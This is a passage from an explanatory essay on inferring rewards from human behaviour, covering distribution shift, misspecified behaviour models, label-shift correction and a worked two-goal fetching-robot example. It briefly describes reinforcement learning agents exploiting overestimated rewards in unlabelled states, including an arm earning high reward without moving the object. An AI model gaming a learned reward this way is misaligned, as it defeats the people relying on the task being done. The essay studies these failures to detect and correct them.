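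The last term is the spread of rewards among people who behaved in the same way, and the network can't change it. The other term is 0 only if f = m(b, s), so training pushes the prediction towards m. This is the posterior mean reward:

m(b, s) = Σ_r P(r | b) r(s), where P(r | b) = P(b | r) P(r) / P(b).

P(r) is how common each reward function was in training, and P(b | r) is the behaviour model. P(b) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The network learns the combined result without separating P(r) from P(b | r), so a change in either can make its predictions wrong.

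Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the network's predictions converge to m as the number of training tasks grows. They assume the network is flexible enough to represent m, that its predictions can't jump arbitrarily between similar inputs, and that training finds the best possible fit. The labelled states must also cover the whole state space, though the number of labels per task need not grow. The result holds for every state and every behaviour that the training distribution can produce.

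When the true reward remains uncertain, m is also the right reward function to optimise. A policy's expected return is a sum of expected rewards, so averaging over the possible reward functions before or after adding up the rewards gives the same answer. The best policy for m therefore has the highest expected return given the behaviour. If the predictions are within δ of m in every state, the learned policy's expected return is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below that maximum.

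### What has to stay the same

Schwarzer and colleagues assume that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. The predictions stay correct under a weaker assumption, that m(b, s) is the same as in training and the new behaviour lies in the training support, the set of behaviours that the training distribution can produce. How often each behaviour occurs can change. For example, sensors might record every walk along the corridor during training, while the deployed system switches on only when somebody reaches square 4. Walks to the left would disappear from the data, but m(b, s) would stay the same for the remaining walks.

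The spread of rewards can change too. Suppose everyone who stopped on square 4 in training valued squares 4 and 5 at 0.5 each. At deployment, half of the people who stop there value only square 4 and the other half value only square 5, in each case at 1. The average reward for each square is the same, and so is the best policy for someone who has to act on that average.

A network trained on limited data will be more accurate on behaviours that were common in training. If users in deployment mostly do things that were rare in training, the network's errors will grow even though m has not changed.

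An assistant can often do well even when m changes, because it only needs the best policy for the predicted reward to still be the best policy for the true reward.

### A two-goal example

Suppose a robot fetches objects for people who each want one of two things, A or B. In training, both goals are equally common, and people reach towards the object they want 90% of the time. The reward is 1 if the robot brings the right object and 0 otherwise. When someone reaches towards A, the probability that they want it is

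(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90.

The network therefore predicts a reward of 0.9 for bringing A and 0.1 for bringing B. The robot brings the object the person reaches for and succeeds 90% of the time.

Now suppose the behaviour model changes, so that deployed users reach away from their goal 90% of the time, perhaps because they push aside the object they don't want. The robot still follows the reach, so it succeeds only 10% of the time. If it accounted for the change, it could do the opposite and succeed 90% of the time.

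Suppose instead that users reach as they did in training, but only 5% of them want A. This is a change in goals. A reach towards A now means that the person wants A with probability

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32,

because most of these reaches come from the many people who want B and happened to reach the wrong way. The network still predicts 0.90. Yet following the reach still succeeds 90% of the time, while the best possible policy, which is always to bring B, succeeds 95% of the time.

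| Deployed users | Chance that a reach to A means A | Success when following the reach | Best possible success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 70% reach towards their goal | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% reach away from their goal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Only 5% want A | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The change in goals lowers the robot's overall success rate by just 5 percentage points, because the bad prediction rarely leads to a worse choice. Only 14% of users now reach towards A, and in those cases the robot succeeds 32% of the time when it could have succeeded 68% of the time. After a reach towards B, the network gives B a probability of 0.90 when the true figure is 0.99, but the robot still brings the right object.

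Following the reach works for 90% of the people who want A and 90% of the people who want B, so it succeeds 90% of the time whatever the mixture. After a change in goals, this robot can therefore lose at most 10 percentage points compared with the best policy. It loses nothing as long as at least 10% of users want each object, because following the reach is still the best policy.

The average also doesn't show who benefits. A robot that always brings B fails everyone who wants A, while the robot with the outdated network brings A to 90% of them.

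A change in goals can do more harm than it did in this example, where a balanced training set had taught the robot to rely on the reach. If only 5% of the training users had wanted A, the robot would have learned to bring B whatever people did. If 95% of the deployed users then wanted A, it would succeed 5% of the time instead of the 95% it could have achieved.

The error can also do more harm when the stakes are unequal. Suppose A is a sharp knife, and bringing it to someone who doesn't want it has a reward of −5. The robot trained on balanced goals still brings A after a reach towards A, because the expected reward it calculates is 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 for A and only 0.1 for B. When only 5% of people want A, this policy gets an average reward of 0.43 per request, compared with 0.95 for always bringing B.

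If behaviour is invertible, meaning that no two goals lead to the same behaviour, a change in how common each goal is does no harm. Only one reward function r has P(b | r) above 0, so P(r | b) is 1 for that function however common it is. Schwarzer and colleagues' mirrored reaches have this property. If every deployed user wanted objects moved to the same corner of the table, a network that had learned the mirroring perfectly would still infer the right location.

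### Indirect methods

An indirect method learns only P(b | r), and P(r) can be supplied later. In the two-goal example, it learns that someone who wants A is nine times as likely to reach towards A as someone who wants B. If an engineer knows that only 5% of the deployed users want A, the method can multiply odds of 9 to 1 by odds of 5 to 95 to get the correct probability, 0.32, that a user who reaches towards A wants A. The robot then always brings B, which is right 95% of the time, the maximum possible.

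This helps only if somebody knows the new mixture. Otherwise, an indirect method also follows the reach and succeeds 90% of the time. The indirect method's accuracy may depend on the goals used in training too, because the behaviour model will be less reliable for reward functions unlike those it was trained on.

An indirect method also has an advantage with goals that nobody had in training. Suppose some users in deployment want a third object, C. A direct method that has learned the training posterior gives C a probability of 0. An indirect method can still predict how someone who wanted C would behave, and the prediction will be useful if the learned behaviour model generalises to C.

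Neither kind of method works well when the behaviour model changes. If users start reaching away from their goals, the stored value of P(b | r) is wrong, and an indirect method also succeeds only 10% of the time. For the same reason, Shah and colleagues' planning network, after training on optimal agents, recovered only 8.5% of the reward from Boltzmann agents.

Some changes in the surroundings affect only direct methods. If the café and the library swap places, a walk to the right suggests a different goal. Shah and colleagues' planner takes a map as input, so it can compute how the same person would walk in the new layout. A direct method also needs the map as input, along with enough training examples with different maps to learn what a walk suggests in each.

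### Behaviour that nobody showed in training

Suppose every user in training reached with one hand, and a user in deployment points with a stick. If no user in training could have done this, the probability P(b | r) of the behaviour b given the reward r is 0 for every r. Bayes' rule then divides 0 by 0, so the training distribution doesn't determine what the behaviour implies about the reward.

A direct method returns a reward anyway. Training never penalised any answer for this input, so the answer depends on how the particular network extrapolates. If the movement closely resembles an ordinary reach, a smooth network will return a reward similar to the one for a reach, which will often be right. It would be wrong if people used the stick to point at things they wanted taken away.

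The danger with an indirect method is false confidence. For example, the learned behaviour model might give the movement a probability of one in a billion if the person wants A and one in a trillion if they want B. Both numbers are extrapolations, but their ratio favours A by 1,000 to 1.

### States that nobody labelled

Even when the behaviour is familiar from training, the inferred reward can be wrong in states that had no reward labels in the training data. This error led Schwarzer and colleagues' robot arm to settle on false peaks in the inferred reward.

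Even a small share of unlabelled states can do great damage, because reinforcement learning searches for high predicted rewards. Suppose an arm can settle in any of 1,000 positions, one with a true reward of 1 and the rest with a reward of 0. The network predicts the rewards of 990 positions perfectly, including the best one. For the other ten, which had no labels, its errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten has a higher predicted reward than the best position. An arm that optimises the predicted reward will therefore usually end up in one of the ten, whereas an arm that moved at random would be in one of them 1% of the time.

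Only overestimates attract the agent in this way. If the network had underestimated all ten positions, the arm would have avoided them and lost nothing. The bound on lost return requires the error to be small in every state, not just on average, because the agent may spend all its time in the state where the error is largest.

People sometimes do unfamiliar things, but unless they are trying to manipulate the system, they don't normally search for the movement that will mislead the network most. A system might therefore tolerate a small share of unfamiliar behaviour and still fail because of an equally small share of unlabelled states.

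Schwarzer and colleagues' training choices reflect this difference. They trained the networks that predict goals or actions for 500 passes through the data, compared with 2,000 for the network that predicts rewards. They had noticed that the loss of precision from shorter training didn't matter when no reinforcement learning agent could exploit it.

### Which errors in the behaviour model are harmless?

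In the two-goal example, the robot kept making the best choice until fewer than half of the reaches went towards the goal. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result about how wrong the assumed model of behaviour can be. If an observer assumes behaviour model f but people follow g, then given unlimited data about people with reward function R, the observer settles on some R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate worked out when R′ must have the same optimal policies as R, and when it must rank all policies in the same order.

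The theorems are about observers who assume a behaviour model, but they also apply to an indirect method that has learned one. In that case, f describes the training group and g describes the deployed group. The theorems also require that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under f, which is close to the condition on support.

An observer who assumes people are Boltzmann rational is guaranteed to infer the right optimal policies if people take the best actions most often in every state, but otherwise may not. This is because any policy that gives every action some chance of being taken fits the Boltzmann formula for some set of action values, and the most frequent action gets the highest value. Suppose the person on square 3 wants the library and moves right 45% of the time, stays 30% and moves left 25%. The observer may misjudge how much they care, but will still conclude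 that moving right is best. If the person dawdles, staying 50% of the time and moving right 40%, the observer will conclude that staying is better than heading for the library.

The observer can rank all policies correctly only if people are Boltzmann-rational and it makes no error except about the value of β. A wrong β rescales the inferred reward, which doesn't change the ranking. Ghosal and colleagues found that a wrong β can seriously harm reward inference, but their observers had only a few pieces of feedback, and β determines how strongly each piece counts. That weighting stops mattering with unlimited data. If the observer instead assumes that people are perfectly optimal, no error in that assumption is guaranteed to be harmless.

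All the standard behaviour models can fail when the discount factor or the belief about how actions work is wrong. Suppose the person stands on square 2, one step from the café and three steps from the library, and gets a single reward on arrival: 1 at the café or 3 at the library. With a discount factor of 0.5, the café is worth 0.5 and the library 0.375, so they go to the café. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the library's reward is less than 1.24. An assistant that plans with 0.9 would then choose the café, although at that discount factor the library's true reward is worth 2.19 from square 2 and the café's only 0.9.

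Chan and colleagues give a similar case. A simulated person who plans at most four steps ahead sees only the nearer of two rewards and goes to it. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the nearer reward can't be much smaller than the other.

Under Skalse and Abate's strict standard, a behaviour model fails if it leads to the wrong optimal policies for even one reward function, and a slightly wrong policy counts as much as a disastrous one. They expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies, but they didn't analyse this case.

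### How large can the damage be?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies the size of the error. It represents a reward function as a list of numbers, θ, and measures the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between the true θ and the inferred θ. It measures differences in behaviour with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of action probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different.

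Their first theorem shows that an assumed behaviour model can be almost exactly right and still lead to a large error in θ. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any recorded dataset, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small divergence in every state, but for whom the squared error in θ exceeds half of its largest possible value.

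In an example from Hong and colleagues, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a θ near 1 makes high numbers better. Suppose the person picks 0.95, and the observer infers that θ is near 1. The person behaves as the observer's model assumes, with one exception: when θ is almost 0, they are about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.95. The interval can be so narrow that this hardly changes the overall distribution, yet it makes a θ near 0 by far the best explanation of this one choice. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the deviation has to be exactly where the recorded action is.

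Their second theorem limits the damage:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The average covers only the states the person visits and only their true reward function. The theorem requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least c. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. This condition seems natural for someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla, but Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task where it fails.

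They also bound the divergence for people with mistaken beliefs or the wrong discount factor. With k actions, rewards of at most R_max in size, and beliefs about the next state that are off by at most Δ, the divergence is at most

2 k R_max Δ / (1 − γ)².

This bound shrinks in proportion to the error in the beliefs, but it can be very loose. In the corridor, with three actions, rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 6. On square 3, the divergence between a Boltzmann-rational person who wants the library and one who wants the café is only about 0.7. So the bound can't rule out that a tiny error in someone's beliefs makes them look as if they had the opposite goal.

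The experiments are more reassuring. On three small grids, simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about later rewards, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the divergence between the assumed model and their actual behaviour. Hong and colleagues then collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people and trained a network to imitate them. These people tended to neglect gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal pilot towards the imitation of the real pilots, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. No small error in the model led to a badly wrong inference.

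This supports the view that better behaviour models lead to better inferred rewards, but the test was easy. The unknown reward was a single number, and the assumed model was shifted in a straight line towards the correct one. A model of a different group of people would be wrong in some other direction. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions don't hold could get catastrophically bad rewards without knowing it.

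Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions. Multiplying a reward function by 100 can move it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a very small reward function is close to its negative, which ranks them in the opposite order. They therefore remove differences that can't affect the ranking and put all reward functions on the same scale before comparing them. By this measure, very mild errors in the behaviour model can produce very large errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that none of the standard behaviour models is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy.

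This can happen with people who have faint preferences. Suppose someone wants the library so mildly that they move right 34% of the time and left 33%. Someone who wants the café just as mildly behaves almost identically, but the two reward functions are opposites. Confusing these people does little harm if they really don't care much, but it could do a lot of harm if they care a lot and choose unreliably.

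The negative theorems and the positive experimental results are compatible, because the theorems cover every possible reward function and the experiments covered a few simple ones. Skalse and Abate noted in 2022 that their negative results may not hold when the observer knows more about which rewards are possible. For example, if only one move in the environment earns any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so an error in it is harmless.

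Labelled pairs provide this kind of knowledge. For example, a network trained only on Schwarzer and colleagues' pick-place tasks had little opportunity to infer anything other than a new goal position. This protection lasts only while the deployed network's users want something from the same family of rewards.

### Labels exist where people need them least

Researchers can label a task with its reward only if somebody knows that reward. Anyone who can write the reward down can give it to the robot directly, so inferring rewards from behaviour is most valuable when people want something that nobody can write down. Those tasks have no labels. The training tasks therefore differ systematically from the tasks that matter most, and collecting more labelled pairs of the same kind won't change that.

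The objection is weak for tasks like moving an object to the spot someone gestures at. Engineers can write the reward for every possible spot, but a deployed robot still has to work out which spot the user means.

It is much stronger for something like how a person wants their household run. Researchers could ask for ratings, as the video platforms do, but they would again have only people's reports. Such wants would probably also be missing from training altogether, whereas object A in the two-goal example was only less common in training than at deployment. A direct method would then infer that the person wants some mixture of the things that people wanted in training. An indirect method could consider new reward functions, but it would need an accurate model of how people pursue goals that were absent from the training data.

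The best reply is that practice tasks may resemble real ones closely enough. People can want different things in the two settings as long as they act on those wants in the same way, and they probably don't start planning in an entirely different way when an experimenter stops telling them what to aim for. Shah and colleagues add that we often have a good idea of what people want in ordinary life. We can use those cases to learn how good people are at getting what they want and where they tend to go wrong, then apply this to less obvious cases.

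Researchers can test this reply by holding back labelled tasks that are less and less like the training tasks and measuring how quickly accuracy falls. The evidence so far is mixed. Cui and colleagues' model of facial reactions was still useful when viewers watched a sorting robot instead of a taxi, but Eckstein and colleagues found that people's learning rates in one simple task barely predicted their learning rates in another. Nobody can run the same test on unlabelled tasks, because checking an inferred reward requires knowing the true one.

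How far we can trust the method in deployment depends on how similar the tasks are to those used in training. If a robot has learned from practice tasks how someone points at objects, it will probably understand them when they point at something they want for themselves. It would be much harder to justify inferring how they want to spend their retirement from how they cross a grid of coloured tiles.

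## Detecting and correcting a mismatch

A deployed system records plenty of behaviour but rarely the rewards behind it. Behaviour alone can be enough to detect a change in people's goals, and even to correct for it. A change in how people act on their goals did far more damage in the two-goal example, but it may be undetectable from behaviour alone. Detecting it requires finding out what at least a few of the system's users wanted.

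### What unlabelled behaviour reveals

Half of the training users in the example wanted A, and people reached towards the object they wanted 90% of the time, so half of all reaches went to A. If only 5% of deployed users want A, the share of reaches to A falls to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. An alarm that goes off when five or fewer out of 20 reaches go to A has a 95% chance of detecting this change, and only a 2% chance of going off if nothing has changed.

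If users still reach as they did in training, the share also reveals how common each goal has become. Let q be the fraction who want A. Then

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.14,

so q = 0.05. With this value, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of 0.32, instead of 0.90, that someone who reaches towards A wants it.

Now suppose that half of the users still want A, but all users reach away from their goal 90% of the time. The share of reaches to A is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5, as in training. No monitor that uses only the reaches can detect the change, however much data it collects. Such a monitor would also miss the change if users became careless and reached towards their goal only 70% of the time.

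Richer recordings might help. If the new users push objects away with the back of the hand, the robot could use a camera to detect the unfamiliar movement, but not what it means. Users who keep getting the wrong object will probably also complain, but a complaint already gives the robot some information about the reward.

### Correcting for a change in goals

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, turned this calculation into a general method. Their motivating example is a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. During an outbreak, more patients have pneumonia, but the disease still looks the same on an X-ray. They call this kind of change label shift. In reward inference, the goal corresponds to the disease and the behaviour to the X-ray.

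The method starts with any predictor of goals from behaviour. On labelled data from training, it measures how often each prediction occurs together with each true goal. On unlabelled data from deployment, it measures how often each prediction occurs. It then solves for the weights w, where each weight is the frequency of a goal at deployment divided by its frequency in training. If the robot's predictor simply follows the reach, the equations are

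0.45 w_A + 0.05 w_B = 0.14

0.05 w_A + 0.45 w_B = 0.86

and the solution is w_A = 0.1 and w_B = 1.9. Finally, the method retrains the network with each A example counting a tenth as much as before and each B example nearly twice as much. An indirect method can use the new goal frequencies without retraining.

The predictor can be biased or inaccurate, because the first set of measurements captures its mistakes. But Lipton and colleagues need three assumptions:

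- People with the same goal behave as they did in training.
- Every goal that occurs at deployment also occurred in training, which rules out users who want a third object, C.
- The predictor responds differently enough to different goals for the equations to have a single solution.

If the third assumption is nearly false, the estimate becomes very noisy. With 1,000 reaches from deployment, the standard error of the estimated 5% is about 1.4 percentage points. It would be about 16 points if people reached towards their goal only 55% of the time, and at 50% the reaches would contain no information about goals.

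Lipton and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs. Their test for a shift detected missing examples of one digit more reliably than a leading method that compared the images directly, and reweighting improved the classifiers' accuracy. However, the researchers created the shifts by resampling the images, which made the first assumption true, and that assumption is the one most in doubt with people.

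The data can sometimes contradict the assumption that people still reach as they did in training. If it holds, the share of reaches to A must lie between 10% and 90%, whatever people want, so a share of 95% would prove that the behaviour model had changed. When the data record behaviour in more detail, a stricter check is possible. Lipton and colleagues describe reweighting the training examples and testing whether their whole distribution then matches the behaviour seen in deployment. A match doesn't prove the assumption, as the example of the reversed reaches shows.

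Two practical problems remain when goals keep changing. First, a long window of recent behaviour gives a more precise estimate, but part of it is out of date. Second, rewards often don't come from a short list. The goal of Schwarzer and colleagues' robot arm could be anywhere in a box, so an engineer would have to divide the box into regions and estimate how common goals in each region had become. Using more regions requires observing more behaviour.

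### Correcting for a change in how often behaviours occur

An older correction makes the opposite assumption. As Lipton and colleagues recount, Shimodaira proposed in 2000 to weight each training example by

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is how common the input x was in training and q(x) is how common it is at deployment. The assumption, called covariate shift, is that the inputs change in frequency but each input still implies the same thing. For reward inference, x is the behaviour, and the posterior mean reward for each behaviour has to stay the same.

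This weighting doesn't improve the robot's prediction when only 5% of users want A. Reaches to A get a weight of 0.14/0.5 = 0.28 and reaches to B get 1.72, but 90% of the training users who reached towards A still wanted it, so the prediction stays at 0.90. Reaches to A became less frequent because fewer users want A, so a user who reaches towards A is now less likely to want it than in training.

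Covariate-shift weighting helps with a different problem, where a network is too small or has too little data to be accurate everywhere. It prioritises accuracy on the behaviours that matter at deployment. Engineers could weight the labelled states in the same way, so that the network is most accurate in the states an agent visits. Video platforms weight survey responses similarly.

Neither correction can fill a gap in the training data. If nobody in training pointed with a stick, p(x) is 0 and there is no example to weight.

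### When a correction makes things worse

The two corrections use the same unlabelled data but can lead to different conclusions. The engineers have to choose between them, and the wrong choice can make the robot perform worse than it would with no correction. The table shows what happens if the engineers always assume that only the goals have changed.

| Deployed users | Reaches to A | Estimated share who want A | Success without correction | Success with correction |
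|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% want A, 90% reach towards their goal | 14% | 5% | 90% | 95% |
| 50% want A, 90% reach away from their goal | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% want A, 90% reach away from their goal | 86% | 95% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% want A, but only 28% of them reach for it | 14% | 5% | 64% | 50% |

In the last row, A has become awkward to reach. Most people who want A therefore reach towards B, as does everyone who wants B. The reaches look the same as those in the first row. The correction gains 5 percentage points in one case and loses 14 in the other, and unlabelled behaviour can't show which case the robot is in.

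*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved a similar result about weighting examples by how common their inputs are at deployment. The weighting can greatly improve the results on one task and badly damage them on another that looks identical to the learner.

They also asked what would guarantee success without labels from deployment. They considered three assumptions: that the inputs have similar distributions in training and deployment, that some single rule predicts well in both, and that covariate shift holds. If either of the first two fails, the remaining assumptions do not guarantee success for any algorithm. Covariate shift is a weak assumption on its own. For example, pointing with a stick may mean the same thing in both groups, but that does not help a network whose training data included no examples of it.

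### What the bounds promise

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, approached the same question from the other side and bounded how large the error at deployment can be. For a rule that sorts inputs into two classes, and leaving out a term that shrinks with more data,

deployment error ≤ training error + d/2 + λ.

Here d measures how well the kind of rule being learned can distinguish the two sets of inputs. Engineers can estimate it without labels by training a classifier to tell training behaviour from deployed behaviour. If the classifier can't do better than guessing, d is near 0. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of training and deployment errors that a single rule of this kind can achieve.

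When only 5% of users want A, following the reach has a training error of 0.1. The share of reaches to A has changed by 0.36, so d/2 is 0.36. Following the reach is also the best joint rule, with an error of 0.1 in each group, so λ is 0.2. The bound is therefore 0.1 + 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.66, which is correct but very loose, since the true error is 0.1.

When users reach away from their goals, d is 0 and the training error is still 0.1. But every rule that does well on one group does badly on the other, so λ is 1. The bound becomes 1.1, which is uninformative because an error can't exceed 1. Only λ reflects the mismatch, and nobody can calculate λ without labels from deployment. A low d is therefore reassuring only if there is independent reason to think that people still act on their goals in the same way.

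Many methods try to reduce d by training a network to represent both groups' inputs so that they can't be told apart. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, 2019) gives a simple counterexample in which the network achieves this and the training error is small, but the predictions still fail at deployment. The reversed reaches have the same structure, since they match the training reaches perfectly without any adjustment, yet the robot is wrong 90% of the time.

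Unlabelled behaviour is still worth collecting. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, no more labels than usual are needed, and most of the data can be unlabelled examples from deployment, which a robot collects by being used.

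### A few fresh labels

Suppose the engineers find out that a user who reached towards B wanted A. The probability of that reach is 0.1 if people reach as they did in training and 0.9 if they reach away from their goals. If these are the only two candidate models, one such labelled pair favours the reversed model by nine to one, and two favour it by 81 to one. Unlabelled behaviour could not have provided this evidence, however much of it the engineers had.

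Real cases need more labels, for two reasons. First, engineers may have good grounds to doubt a reversal. If they gave it a probability of one in 1,000 beforehand, two surprising pairs raise this only to about 7%, and four raise it to 87%. Second, there are more than two candidates. If users reach towards their goal 70% of the time, estimating that figure to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 labelled pairs. Still, when both goals are equally common and equally important, the robot only has to determine whether the figure is above half.

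What the engineers can learn also depends on how they get the labels. If they tell users which object to request, they learn how people act on a goal but not how common each goal is. If they ask users what they wanted, they learn both, provided people answer and answer accurately. Labels from a few volunteers may also be a poor guide to other users, because some people may reach towards their goals and others away from them.

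The new labels can easily get lost among the old ones. Suppose the robot has 1,000 labelled pairs from training and 20 from users who reach away from their goals. In the pooled data, about 88% of reaches go towards the goal, so a network trained on all of it will keep following the reach. Ben-David and colleagues instead minimise a weighted error,

α × (error on deployment labels) + (1 − α) × (error on training labels).

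In this example, the robot changes its behaviour only if α is above 0.5. Raising α gives more weight to a handful of pairs, which may be unusual, and less to data from people who may act differently. Ben-David and colleagues show how to choose α from the amount of data and the difference between the groups. When they classified reviews as positive or negative, intermediate values of α worked better than using only the old labels, using only the new ones, or counting every example equally.

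### Training on many kinds of people

Labels would be less urgent if the training data already included people who reach away from their goals. Schwarzer and colleagues' convergence result allows this, since it requires a fixed distribution of behaviour but doesn't require all demonstrators to be of the same kind. Shah and colleagues similarly suggested that indirect methods could learn from many demonstrators which kinds of planner are likely.

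Variety alone doesn't tell the robot what kind of person it is dealing with. If half of the training users reached towards their goals and half reached away, a reach to A would leave a 50% chance that the user wanted A. The robot would no longer be confidently wrong about the users who reach away, but it would succeed only half of the time with each group. That is up from 10% for the users who reach away and down from 90% for the others.

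Broad training helps when something else distinguishes the groups. For example, if people who reach away use the back of the hand, the network can learn to interpret each movement correctly. The network could also receive one earlier request from the same user, along with the object they wanted. It would then identify the user's habit correctly 90% of the time and bring the right object 82% of the time, whichever group the user belonged to. With three earlier requests, it would bring the right object 88% of the time, close to the maximum of 90%. Broad training reduces the number of new labels needed because the network doesn't have to learn a new habit from scratch. But it can't prepare the network for a habit that no training user had.

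Guarding against every possible habit would also be a mistake. If a robot had to do as well as possible in the worst case, and reversal was one of the possibilities, it would toss a coin. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for reward models that score text written by language models. The reward models were trained to do well even on the least favourable data within a chosen distance of the training data. The distance was total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Scores on a standard benchmark rose as this distance increased to 0.2, and fell beyond that. The robot's training users reach towards their goal 90% of the time. Careless users who do so 70% of the time are 0.2 away from them, and reversed users who reach away 90% of the time are 0.8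 away, so a moderate safeguard would cover the careless users but not the reversed ones.

### Do pretrained models transfer better?

Language models and vision-language models have learned from an enormous variety of human behaviour and descriptions of it, so they might recognise that someone is pushing an object away even if no labelled pair shows this. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest using pretrained models of images or behaviour to reduce the number of labels needed, but they did not use such models in their own experiments.

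Recent tests of reward models for text give some idea of what to expect. These models start from pretrained language models and learn from pairs of responses, with one labelled as better. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The datasets differed in prompts, writing styles and labelling procedures. To simulate people supervising systems more capable than themselves, the researchers trained a small model on the original labels and then used it to label new examples for a larger model.

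Results on the original dataset did not reliably predict results on other datasets. In one case, the larger model beat its small teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on but by 0.52 points on another. These are averages of three runs, so chance could explain a difference that small. Other differences were much larger. One method that used the large model's own reasoning to help label the data gained 9.95 points over the teacher on a new dataset but lost 15.67 points on the original one.

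Le and colleagues suspected that training on a narrow dataset overwrites useful features that the model learned in pretraining, so they added a penalty for moving its internal representations away from their pretrained values. The penalty gave the best or equal best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, which supports their explanation. But one model trained with it still scored 2.61 points lower than its small teacher on a new dataset, although it scored higher than the teacher on the original dataset and on a third one.

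Pretraining doesn't protect against trivial changes either. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs of leading reward models in ways that should not affect which response is better. Accuracy often fell substantially, sometimes to well below chance. Training the models to give similar scores to paraphrases made them more robust, even to other kinds of alteration. For the robot, the equivalent would be to show it the same request made with either hand, at different speeds and from different angles.

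All of these models judge text, and none has to infer what someone wants from a failed attempt to get it. Their results show that pretrained features can help with transfer but don't guarantee it. A direct test for reward inference would show a pretrained model recordings of people pursuing known goals badly, including mistakes that people rarely write about, and compare the goals it infers with the actual ones. Even a model with a perfect score would need other evidence in the case of the reversed reaches, where two people behave identically but want opposite things.

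### Asking the user

A robot could ask what the user wants whenever it is unsure. This works well for uncertainty that is present in the training data. After a reach to A, the original robot gives A a probability of 0.90, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption is less bad than a 10% chance of bringing the wrong object.

After the users' reaches reverse, though, the network still outputs 0.90, so it will get nine out of ten requests wrong without asking any more often than before. A popular way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. This method will also miss the change, because all of the networks learned from the same users that a reach to A means A, and so they will agree.

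Disagreement between the networks is more useful for behaviour that nobody showed in training. Their answers will often differ on such behaviour, and the robot can then ask instead of guessing. However, the networks may also happen to give the same wrong answer.

Asking at random would cover the case where the robot is confident but wrong. If the robot asks about one request in 20, it will get two labelled pairs in about 40 requests, enough in the simplest case to favour the right behaviour model by 81 to one. The questions take a little of users' time even when the robot is confident and right. Stiber and colleagues' participants didn't mind unnecessary questions in a short experiment, but people might feel differently after a year.

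### Labelling the states an agent visits

New labels for behaviour don't help when the error is in states that had no reward labels. For these cases, Schwarzer and colleagues suggested adding reward labels to the states the agent visits as it learns. The agent's search for high predicted rewards then helps, because it leads the agent to the errors that matter.

The arm with 1,000 possible positions, ten of them unlabelled, moves to the position with the highest predicted reward. Someone labels that position, and the network corrects its prediction. This repeats until the arm settles in the best position. On average, only 1.6 of the ten unlabelled positions have a predicted reward above the best position's true reward of 1, so one or two labels would usually be enough. A realistic environment would have far more positions, and correcting one prediction could create errors in others.

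For a new task, the user could provide the labels, since they might be able to judge a state when they see it even if they couldn't have described it in advance. If the network has inferred the wrong goal from the user's behaviour, labels from the training tasks won't correct this, because they will only make its predictions more accurate for that goal.

Engineers can also look for signs of a mismatch without labelling every example. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking the distribution of reward scores, disagreement between checks, and cases with unusually high rewards but little independent support. It also advises testing the trained agent against a standard other than the reward model used to train it. Such a test would detect a robot arm that earns high rewards without moving the object.

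### Combining learned and assumed behaviour models

Shah and colleagues concluded that systems will need a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases. One way is to start from an assumption and let labelled pairs override it. Suppose the engineers assume that people reach towards what they want, and give this assumption the weight of ten earlier observations, nine towards the goal and one away. If the first two deployed users reach away from their goals, the estimated share of reaches towards the goal falls only to 75%, so the robot keeps following the reach. If the habit really has reversed, the estimate falls below half only after nine reversed pairs in a row. The assumption makes the robot less likely to be misled by flukes, but slower to recognise a real change.

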